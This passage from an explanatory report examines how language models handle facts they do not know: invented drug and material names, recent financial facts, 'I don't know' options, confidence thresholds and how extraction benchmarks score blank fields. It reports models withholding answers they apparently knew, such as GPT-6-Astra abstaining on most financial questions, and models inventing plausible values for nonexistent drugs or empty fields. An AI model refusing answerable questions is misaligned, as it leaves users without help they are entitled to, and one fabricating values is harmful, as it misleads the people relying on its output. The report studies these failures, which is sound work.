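Meditron3, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training, accepted invented drugs about twice as often as Qwen2.5 in the open task. The lower rates in the multiple-choice task don't prove that the "non-existent drug" option helped, because the open question is worded as if the drug exists and the middle column leaves out cases where a model chose an unrelated definition. To measure the option's effect, researchers would have to ask the same question with and without it.

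Larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and two Gemini models, chose the matching definition more often than the small ones. Asking the models to reason first made them reject more of the invented drugs, but also a few more of the real ones.

Some of these answers are partly reasonable. The ending of the name does indicate a class, so "probably an antibiotic, judging by the name" would be a fair inference, but the name gives no basis for claims about what the drug does. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that had accepted an invented drug and found facts about real drugs in 55 of them (79%). Often the model had treated the invented name as another name for a real drug and described that drug's properties.

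Among the open answers that accepted an invented drug, only 2% of those from Gemini 3 Flash expressed any uncertainty that might warn a reader, compared with 27% for OLMo and 34% for Meditron3.

Models can make the same mistake with real drugs. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. Someone using a model to fill a table of half-lives from memory could check the names against a drug register first. That would catch "dimicillin", but not a real drug listed with the half-life of a related one.

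Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025), in *AGAPI-Agents*, tested materials in a similar way. Their system connects GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to materials databases and simulation programs. They wrote 30 requests for properties of materials that the main database doesn't contain, using fictional entry numbers and unlikely compounds such as Pb₃As₄. They counted refusals and statements that no value exists separately from numbers, and had a third category for answers that were neither:

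| | Invented number | Refusal or null | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| With tools | 1 | 17 | 12 |

The fabrication rate fell from 27% to 3%. When a search finds no match, the database returns an explicit null and the system requires the model to report it, so the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. But clear abstentions rose only from 13 to 17, and a program couldn't easily turn the 12 ambiguous answers into table entries. The test didn't try instructing the model to write null without giving it tools.

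In another test, Lee and colleagues created 60 hypothetical compounds by swapping elements in well-known crystals. Without tools, the model's band gap estimates were off by 1.25 eV on average. They clustered around the textbook value for the original crystal, so the model seems to have used the value of the nearest familiar substance, as with the drugs. With tools, the average error was only 0.003 eV, but the reference values came from the same program that the tools used, so this only shows that the model copied the output correctly.

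### Financial facts with and without the option

Questions about invented names can't show whether a model abstains too often, because abstaining is always the right answer. For *FinCutBench*, a benchmark that sorts financial facts by the month they became public, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions about real facts with and without an option to abstain. The benchmark's main purpose is to find out how recent a model's knowledge is, since prior knowledge of share prices would spoil a test of how well a model predicts them.

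The comparison used 1,800 questions about facts from January to September 2026, such as interest rate decisions, events in particular industries and movements of share prices. Half of the questions were in Chinese and half in English. Each had four possible answers, and the models had no documents or search tools. In one version the model had to choose an answer. In the other it could also reply "IDK", but the prompt told it to do so only when "the available information is insufficient". Each model answered every question three times in each version:

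| Model | Correct when forced | Abstained | Correct, of answers given | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 18.9% | 17.4% |

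The last four columns describe the version with "IDK", and the wrong answers follow from the other figures. The overall accuracy is the product of two measures:

overall accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy

GPT-6-Astra answered 3.6% of the questions and got 98.4% of those right, so it answered about 3.5% of all the questions correctly. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the other 96.4% it would have got right if it had answered them.

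With the "I don't know" option, Astra answered about 65 of the 1,800 questions per run and got 64 right. When forced to answer, it got about 968 right. Assuming it would have done equally well on those 65 questions without the option, it withheld correct answers in about 904 of its 1,735 abstentions, or 52%.

Some of these would have been lucky guesses, since a blind guess among four answers is right a quarter of the time. Suppose that Astra either knew a withheld answer or guessed blindly. If *k* is the number it knew, then

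*k* + (1,735 − *k*) ÷ 4 = 904

and *k* is about 630, or 36% of the withheld answers. In practice a model may also be able to rule out one or two options, so the line between knowing and guessing is less sharp. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Withheld answers that would have been right | Withheld answers that the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 37% | 16% |
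| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 7% |

For the last three models, most abstentions were justified, because the withheld answers would have been only slightly more accurate than blind guesses. Terra abstained least and gave the most correct answers, but nearly half of its answers were wrong. Astra almost never gave a wrong answer, but it withheld many answers that would have been correct.

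Part of Astra's caution was appropriate. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, so it could hardly have known most of the facts from the summer. Li and colleagues found that its accuracy fell until June and then stayed low. But the benchmark has 200 questions per month, so even if all 65 of Astra's answers were to January questions, they would cover only about a third of that month.

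The wording of the prompt may have contributed to Astra's abstentions. It first mentions that no tools or internet search are available, then allows "IDK" when the available information is insufficient. A model could take "available information" to mean information in the prompt, which contained none. "If you do not remember the answer" would be clearer. The other models received the same text and abstained less, so Astra may read it more literally. A rerun with the clearer wording would show whether the original wording caused some of the abstentions.

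These forced accuracies would also be lower in a real table, because a model has a 25% chance of picking the right answer out of four by guessing, but almost no chance of guessing a company's exact quarterly profit.

### Can the option itself cause abstention?

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that an "Unknown" option makes models abstain on questions they can answer. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 true-or-false questions and 2,000 four-option questions, all of which had an answer. They then added "Unknown" to the options.

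On the true-or-false questions, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 69.4% of the questions in one of the two sets. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

The option's wording hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option's position also made little difference.

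Ling and colleagues also repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the "I don't know" option. The models got 66% right. Since random guessing would get 50%, they estimate that the models knew the answer in about 32% of these cases and would have guessed in the rest. This is close to the 36% estimated for Astra's withheld financial answers. The option therefore kept the models from giving some answers they knew, but about two thirds of the abstentions replaced guesses.

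Even some of that third may not be abstention in the usual sense. The true-or-false questions are logic puzzles that list some facts and ask whether a conclusion follows. In one of the sets, the proof can take as many as 20 steps. In their source datasets, "Unknown" is a standard answer meaning that the facts neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A model that fails to find a long proof may answer "Unknown" because it wrongly decides that there isn't one.

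Two other results fit this explanation. The models chose "Unknown" more often when the proof was longer, and when asked why, they gave the question itself as the reason in at least 94.6% of cases. They could also have used "Cerulean" to express the missing verdict. Ling and colleagues instead conclude that models have learned to imitate abstention. They found that instruction tuning made the problem worse in small versions of Gemma 4, but that it largely disappeared in versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

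The option also has a benefit that answerable questions can't show. On puzzles where "Unknown" was correct, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, and without the option they would have got every one of these wrong. If only accuracy counts, the option costs 19.8 points on answerable questions and gains 85.1 on the others. It pays off when more than

19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 85.1) ≈ 19%

of the questions have no answer. With a penalty for wrong answers, it would pay off sooner.

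For recalled facts, the four-option questions are the better guide, because many of them came from school science and medical exams. Adding an "I don't know" option to those questions did almost no harm. In *FinCutBench*, a similar option led to abstention rates of 64% to 96%. The exam questions covered well-known facts, and the models got at least three quarters of them right without the option, while the financial questions concerned recent details. The extra option alone therefore doesn't make models abstain widely, but it seems to when the facts are unfamiliar or the prompt encourages abstaining.

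A developer can repeat Ling and colleagues' rerun to measure how much an "I don't know" option hurts results. If the withheld answers are no better than guesses, the option is working as intended. True-or-false fields need this check most because their results fell furthest.

### Stating how sure the model must be

With only an "Insufficient information" option, the confidence needed to answer can vary between models. A prompt can instead state a threshold, for example: "Answer only if you are more than 90% confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, a mistake loses 9 points, and 'I don't know' scores 0." The penalty follows Kalai and colleagues' formula, which deducts only 1 point for a mistake at a 50% threshold.

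Suppose a model's confidence is accurate, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. If the prompt tells it to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right, and at most 90% of those it withholds would have been right. On a question with four options, a threshold below 25% would never make it abstain, because its best option always has at least a 25% chance of being right.

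The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the standard each model applied in *FinCutBench*, where the prompt stated none. The standard should lie between the accuracy of the withheld answers and that of the given ones. This range is 52% to 98% for Astra and 37% to 76% for Sol. For Terra it is only 30% to 52%, so Terra can't have been withholding everything below 90%.

The next table applies the penalties to the published results. It shows the points a model would have earned per 100 questions:

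| Model | Forced, threshold 50% | With "IDK", threshold 50% | With "IDK", threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | +8 | +3 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −17 | +6 | −18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −25 | +6 | −31 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −29 | +2 | −56 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | −24 | +2 | −137 |

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the "IDK" option improves every score except Astra's, which would be higher if it always answered. When a wrong answer loses nine times as many points, only Astra's score stays above zero. Ideally, a stated threshold would make Astra answer more often in the first case and Terra less often in the second.

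A confidence threshold requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy. The models that classified enzymes from memory and Setiawan's three small models were far more confident in recalled answers than their accuracy justified. A threshold does little to stop such a model from giving wrong answers.

The financial results are more encouraging. All five models were more accurate on the questions they answered than on the full set, which suggests that they could at least partly separate questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. This doesn't show that they would respond to a threshold in the prompt. A developer can test that by asking the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. If the model uses the threshold, coverage should fall as the threshold rises, and selective accuracy should stay above it. If neither coverage nor selective accuracy changes, the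 threshold has no effect, and filtering the answers afterwards by measured accuracy would be safer.

### What closed-book scores count as a mistake

Published closed-book scores often don't measure how much a model invents. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. The strongest models rarely failed completely (2.7% of questions for GPT-5.5 and 2.4% for Kimi K3), while Qwen3.5-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, did so on 81%. But an answer counted as failed if it contained something incorrect or none of the accepted answers, so "I don't know" counted the same as an invention and the 81% is not a fabrication rate.

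Every question in this benchmark has at least two published answers. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. Kimi K3 had the best result but gave all the accepted answers for only 52.4% of the questions. When it gave just one, that answer was supported by a source but incomplete. A table with a single date field has no room for both dates even if the model can recall them, so disputed facts need a field that accepts several values.

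*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does give credit for abstaining. It asks for a short description of a person or thing that must include three facts, such as an actor's occupation, place of birth and children. Each correct fact earns one point. A model that declines to answer gets one point out of three, while one that describes the wrong kind of thing gets none. A model therefore scores higher on average by answering when it expects to get more than one fact right, which means an average chance of more than about one third per fact.

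The credit applies only to the whole answer. If a model gives the correct occupation and answers "I don't know" for the other two facts, it gets one point. It also gets one point if it invents a wrong birthplace and number of children, because omitted facts count the same as false ones. Inventing them therefore has the higher expected score if there is any chance of guessing correctly.

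## How extraction benchmarks score an empty field

Extraction benchmarks can give credit for a correct null, but not all of them do, and some contain hardly any empty fields to test.

### Two systems and the share of empty cells

Call the system from the earlier 100-cell example System A. System B reads documents more accurately but never abstains:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values in the 60 cells that have one | 48 | 54 |
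| Wrong values in those cells | 6 | 6 |
| Nulls in those cells | 6 | 0 |
| Correct nulls in the 40 empty cells | 36 | 0 |
| Inventions in the 40 empty cells | 4 | 40 |
| Score on present values alone | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| Score on all cells | 84 ÷ 100 = 84% | 54 ÷ 100 = 54% |

System B wins on present values and System A on all cells, but the second result depends on how many cells are empty. If *e* is the share of empty cells and both systems otherwise behave the same way, their scores on all cells are

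System A: 0.8 × (1 − *e*) + 0.9 × *e* = 0.8 + 0.1*e*

System B: 0.9 × (1 − *e*)

Systems A and B score the same when *e* is 10%. With fewer empty cells, System B scores higher, even though the benchmark gives full credit for nulls. But when 90% of cells are empty, a program that writes null everywhere scores 90%, higher than System A's 89%.

### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested six models on 35 PDFs, including credit agreements and company financial reports. The team, from the company Contextual AI, published the benchmark in February 2026. Its scoring software distinguishes three states of a field:

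- a value, as in `{"band_gap": 2.4}`
- an explicit null, as in `{"band_gap": null}`
- a missing key, as in `{}`

An error is an omission if the annotators recorded a value and the model left out the key, and a hallucination if they recorded null and the model gave a value. Ferguson and colleagues separate the two because a hallucination adds false information to a database, while an omission loses true information. The output format limits this distinction. OpenAI's Structured Outputs, for instance, doesn't let a model leave out a key, so an omission has to appear as null or an empty entry.

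The paper doesn't report separate rates for omissions and hallucinations, only the share of outputs that were valid JSON and the share of fields that passed. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, at 6.9%. Pass rates are so low mainly because no model produced valid output for the financial reports, whose 369-field schema accounts for 84% of field checks. Every field in an invalid record counts as failed, whether the correct entry was a number or a null. In valid records, between 65.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 80.4% (GPT-5) of fields passed, but the failures still combine omissions with hallucinations.

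Ferguson and colleagues don't state how many fields should have been null. In their basic prompt, they asked for "all the required information" and never mentioned null, so a hallucination rate from this test would describe how models behave when they aren't told to leave a field empty if the information is missing.

The other benchmark appeared in July 2026. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, compared 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents, and the prompts they wrote told models to use null for anything not in the document. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranked first. For single fields, their rules are:

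| Right entry | System's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Same value | Correct |
| Value | Different value | Wrong |
| Value | Null or missing key | Wrong |
| Null | Null or missing key | Correct |
| Null | Value | Wrong |

Each result counts toward both precision and recall, so a correct null raises both and an invented value lowers both. System A would score 84% on each and System B 54%. In lists of records, by contrast, an extra record lowers only precision, a missed record lowers only recall, and a correctly empty list adds to neither.

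This rule is sensible for a single overall score, but it gives an invention the same weight as an omission. A system with 54 correct values, 6 wrong ones, 30 correct nulls and 10 inventions would also score 84%, even though its fabrication rate is 25%, compared with 10% for System A.

A document scores zero if the system returns no JSON object for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for the 35 documents with more than 150 fields and scored 0% on them. Under the published rules, an empty record, `{}`, would have earned credit for every blank field in those documents, including those in parts of tax returns that the taxpayer didn't file.

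Zhang and colleagues say the characteristic failure on dense forms is inventing a value for a blank field. In one of their examples, a statement of payments from a health insurance programme, the status of each service line is blank. The extraction service Datalab filled it with the status of the whole claim, such as "APPROVES", and GPT-5.4 Nano entered part of a heading. Both put real text from the page in the wrong place, which was also a common error in earlier experiments. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 correctly left the status empty, but it also left out two payment amounts that were on the page.

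On dense documents, the combined score (F1, which balances precision and recall) was 95.5% for LlamaIndex's best system, 95.4% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 76.4% for GPT-5.4 Nano. The results include no error rate for blank fields, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 Nano mostly misread values or filled in fields that should have been blank.

The share of blank fields is also uncertain. For the scanned forms, people checked 16,534 entries and marked the location of the value for 84% of them. Most of the other 16% were blank, so the share of blanks is between 8% and 16%. At 8%, System B would score higher than System A (83% vs. 81%), but at 16% it would score lower (76% vs. 82%). The true share is probably higher, because the checked entries can't include every field. The 18 sets of tax returns alone have more than 24,000 schema fields.

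Some of the reference nulls may also be wrong. For ordinary business documents, the researchers accepted an entry, including null, when several extraction systems agreed on it. If those systems all missed a value, null would be recorded as the correct answer.

### VAREX and forms with few blanks

*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai et al., 2026) uses 1,777 US government forms. Its standard prompt includes the sentence "Return null for fields you cannot find." But the benchmark gives models little opportunity to do this correctly, because a program filled in the forms with made-up names, addresses and other data, and these values became the reference answers. A check confirmed that each value was visible in the finished document. One form, about housing for migrant farm workers, has printed lines for meals and utility charges, but its schema asks for neither.

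The paper doesn't report how many of the 21,084 fields it scores are empty, but this method should leave few or none. A null then scores the same as a wrong value, so guessing can only raise a system's score, and System B would beat System A by 90% to 80%. The accuracies of Gemini 2.5 Pro (98.0%) and GPT-4o (94.8%) measure how well these models read completed forms, not what they would do with a blank line.

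The benchmark does give some evidence of models wrongly leaving fields empty. The h2oVL model with 2 billion parameters left 27% of fields empty, and the one with 800 million left 52% empty. The larger model got 61.3% of all fields right. If every field had a value, it was right in about 84% of the fields it filled (61.3 ÷ 73), and most of its errors were blanks.

These fields may be blank because the models never reached them, rather than because they found no value to enter. The h2oVL models received a template with empty values instead of the usual prompt, so they could return a field unchanged. The smaller model was also 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of a form's fields as on the last quarter. Barzelay and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the capacity to finish the output.

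### EviBench and contradictory sources

The other benchmarks' results don't include separate rates for entries that should be empty. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, comes closest. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated its 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, along with the reference answers. Human reviewers checked them all and corrected them where necessary. The tested models receive some combination of images, video, sound and text, and fill in several fields, including an answer option, a value, their sources and a true-or-false field for abstaining. For 668 questions (21%), the reference answer is to abstain.

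The first two columns of rates follow from the published abstention rates. The last column is the researchers' own hallucination rate:

| Model | Failed to abstain when required | Abstained when an answer was available | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.4% | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 22.3% | 11.3% |
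| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.0% | 19.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 21.4% | 22.1% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 44.3% | 32.8% | 21.5% |
| TLive-Omni-4B | 52.7% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 77.4% | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 84.1% | 26.2% | 32.3% |

Five of the six closed models almost always abstained when a question had no answer, but they also declined about a fifth of the questions they could have answered. The two Qwen models abstained more often on questions with an answer than on those without one, which is worse than abstaining at random.

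The hallucination rate counts an output if the model answers where it should abstain, cites a source it didn't receive, or gives a wrong value. Even ignoring citations, System A would have a rate of 10% and System B 46%, because their six misread values count too. This explains why the models rank differently across the columns. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest hallucination rate, but it failed to abstain more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 failed to abstain on only about 20 questions, or 0.6% of the total, so most of its 15.3% must come from other errors.

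Outputs that don't fit the schema are excluded from the hallucination rate. For TLive-Omni-9B, this removed 101 outputs. If none of them contained a hallucination, its rate over all questions would be 20.8%, and if all of them did, it would be 24.0%. The effect is small here, and Shan and colleagues publish the number of valid outputs for the open models, so readers can check it. But a model like Haiku 4.5, which answered every required form in the *PhantomFill* posts test with prose, would have no hallucination rate, even though its refusals were honest.

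Failures to abstain can include values that appear in a source, so they don't measure fabrication alone. In 426 of the 668 cases, the sources contradict each other, and the other 242 lack enough evidence. In one contradictory case, the size chart lists a measurement as 52 cm and the edited product description lists it as 55 cm. A model that returns either number counts as hallucinating, even though the number is in a source. The Qwen models were poor at detecting contradictions, so many of their failures may be answers of this kind. The 242 cases without enough evidence are the ones that resemble an empty table cell, but Shan and colleagues don't report abstention separately for them.

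### Placeholders that look like findings

Apple's benchmark uses a different convention for missing data. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, gave models about 1,800 images, each with its own schema. When a required field has no readable value, their prompt tells the model to use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise to fill in a placeholder. The next table applies these rules to fields like those in earlier sections:

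| Required field | Placeholder | How a reader could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Compound name (text) | # | Missing |
| Date of measurement | 1970-01-01 | Measured in 1970 |
| Band gap in eV (number) | 0 | The material has no band gap, like a metal |
| Toxic to pets (true or false) | false | Safe for pets |
| Toxicity level (fixed list that starts with "non_toxic") | non_toxic | Someone found it harmless |
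| Minimum temperature in °C (−10 or higher) | −10 | The plant survives frost |

The last two placeholders are the most misleading. For a field with a fixed list of permitted values, the rule fills in the first one, so the supposed finding depends on the order in which a developer listed them. For a number with a lower limit, it fills in the lowest valid value, so a tropical houseplant whose source gives no minimum temperature would appear to be the hardiest plant in the database.

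Software can safely delete every "#" and flag dates in 1970, but it can't treat 0, false or "non_toxic" the same way because some of those entries will be real. Anyone who averages the band gap column would include the zeros and get too low an average. A user who filters for pet-safe plants would also get every plant whose toxicity nobody recorded.

The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values, so Feng and colleagues intend the placeholders as an alternative to guessing. The placeholders give each missing field one predictable entry that fits the schema, which makes automatic scoring easier. But a 0 in the band gap column is still a concrete value that the source doesn't contain. A null or "not stated" would be just as predictable, though the schema would have to permit it.

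The researchers used the same rules to produce the reference answers. A model therefore gets credit for writing 0 where the image shows no number, and a null there would count as wrong. If System A wrote null in its 36 correctly empty cells, its score would fall from 84% to 48%, below System B's 54%. If it used the placeholders, it would score 84%, but its table would not show which cells were empty.

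Feng and colleagues publish only combined accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 71.5% of the reference fields exactly and GPT-5 matched 61.2%, but they don't report how many of those fields held placeholders. The score covers only fields that appear in the reference answer. As the researchers acknowledge, a model can add many fields that the reference lacks and still score well, so an invented value in an optional field may not lower the score.
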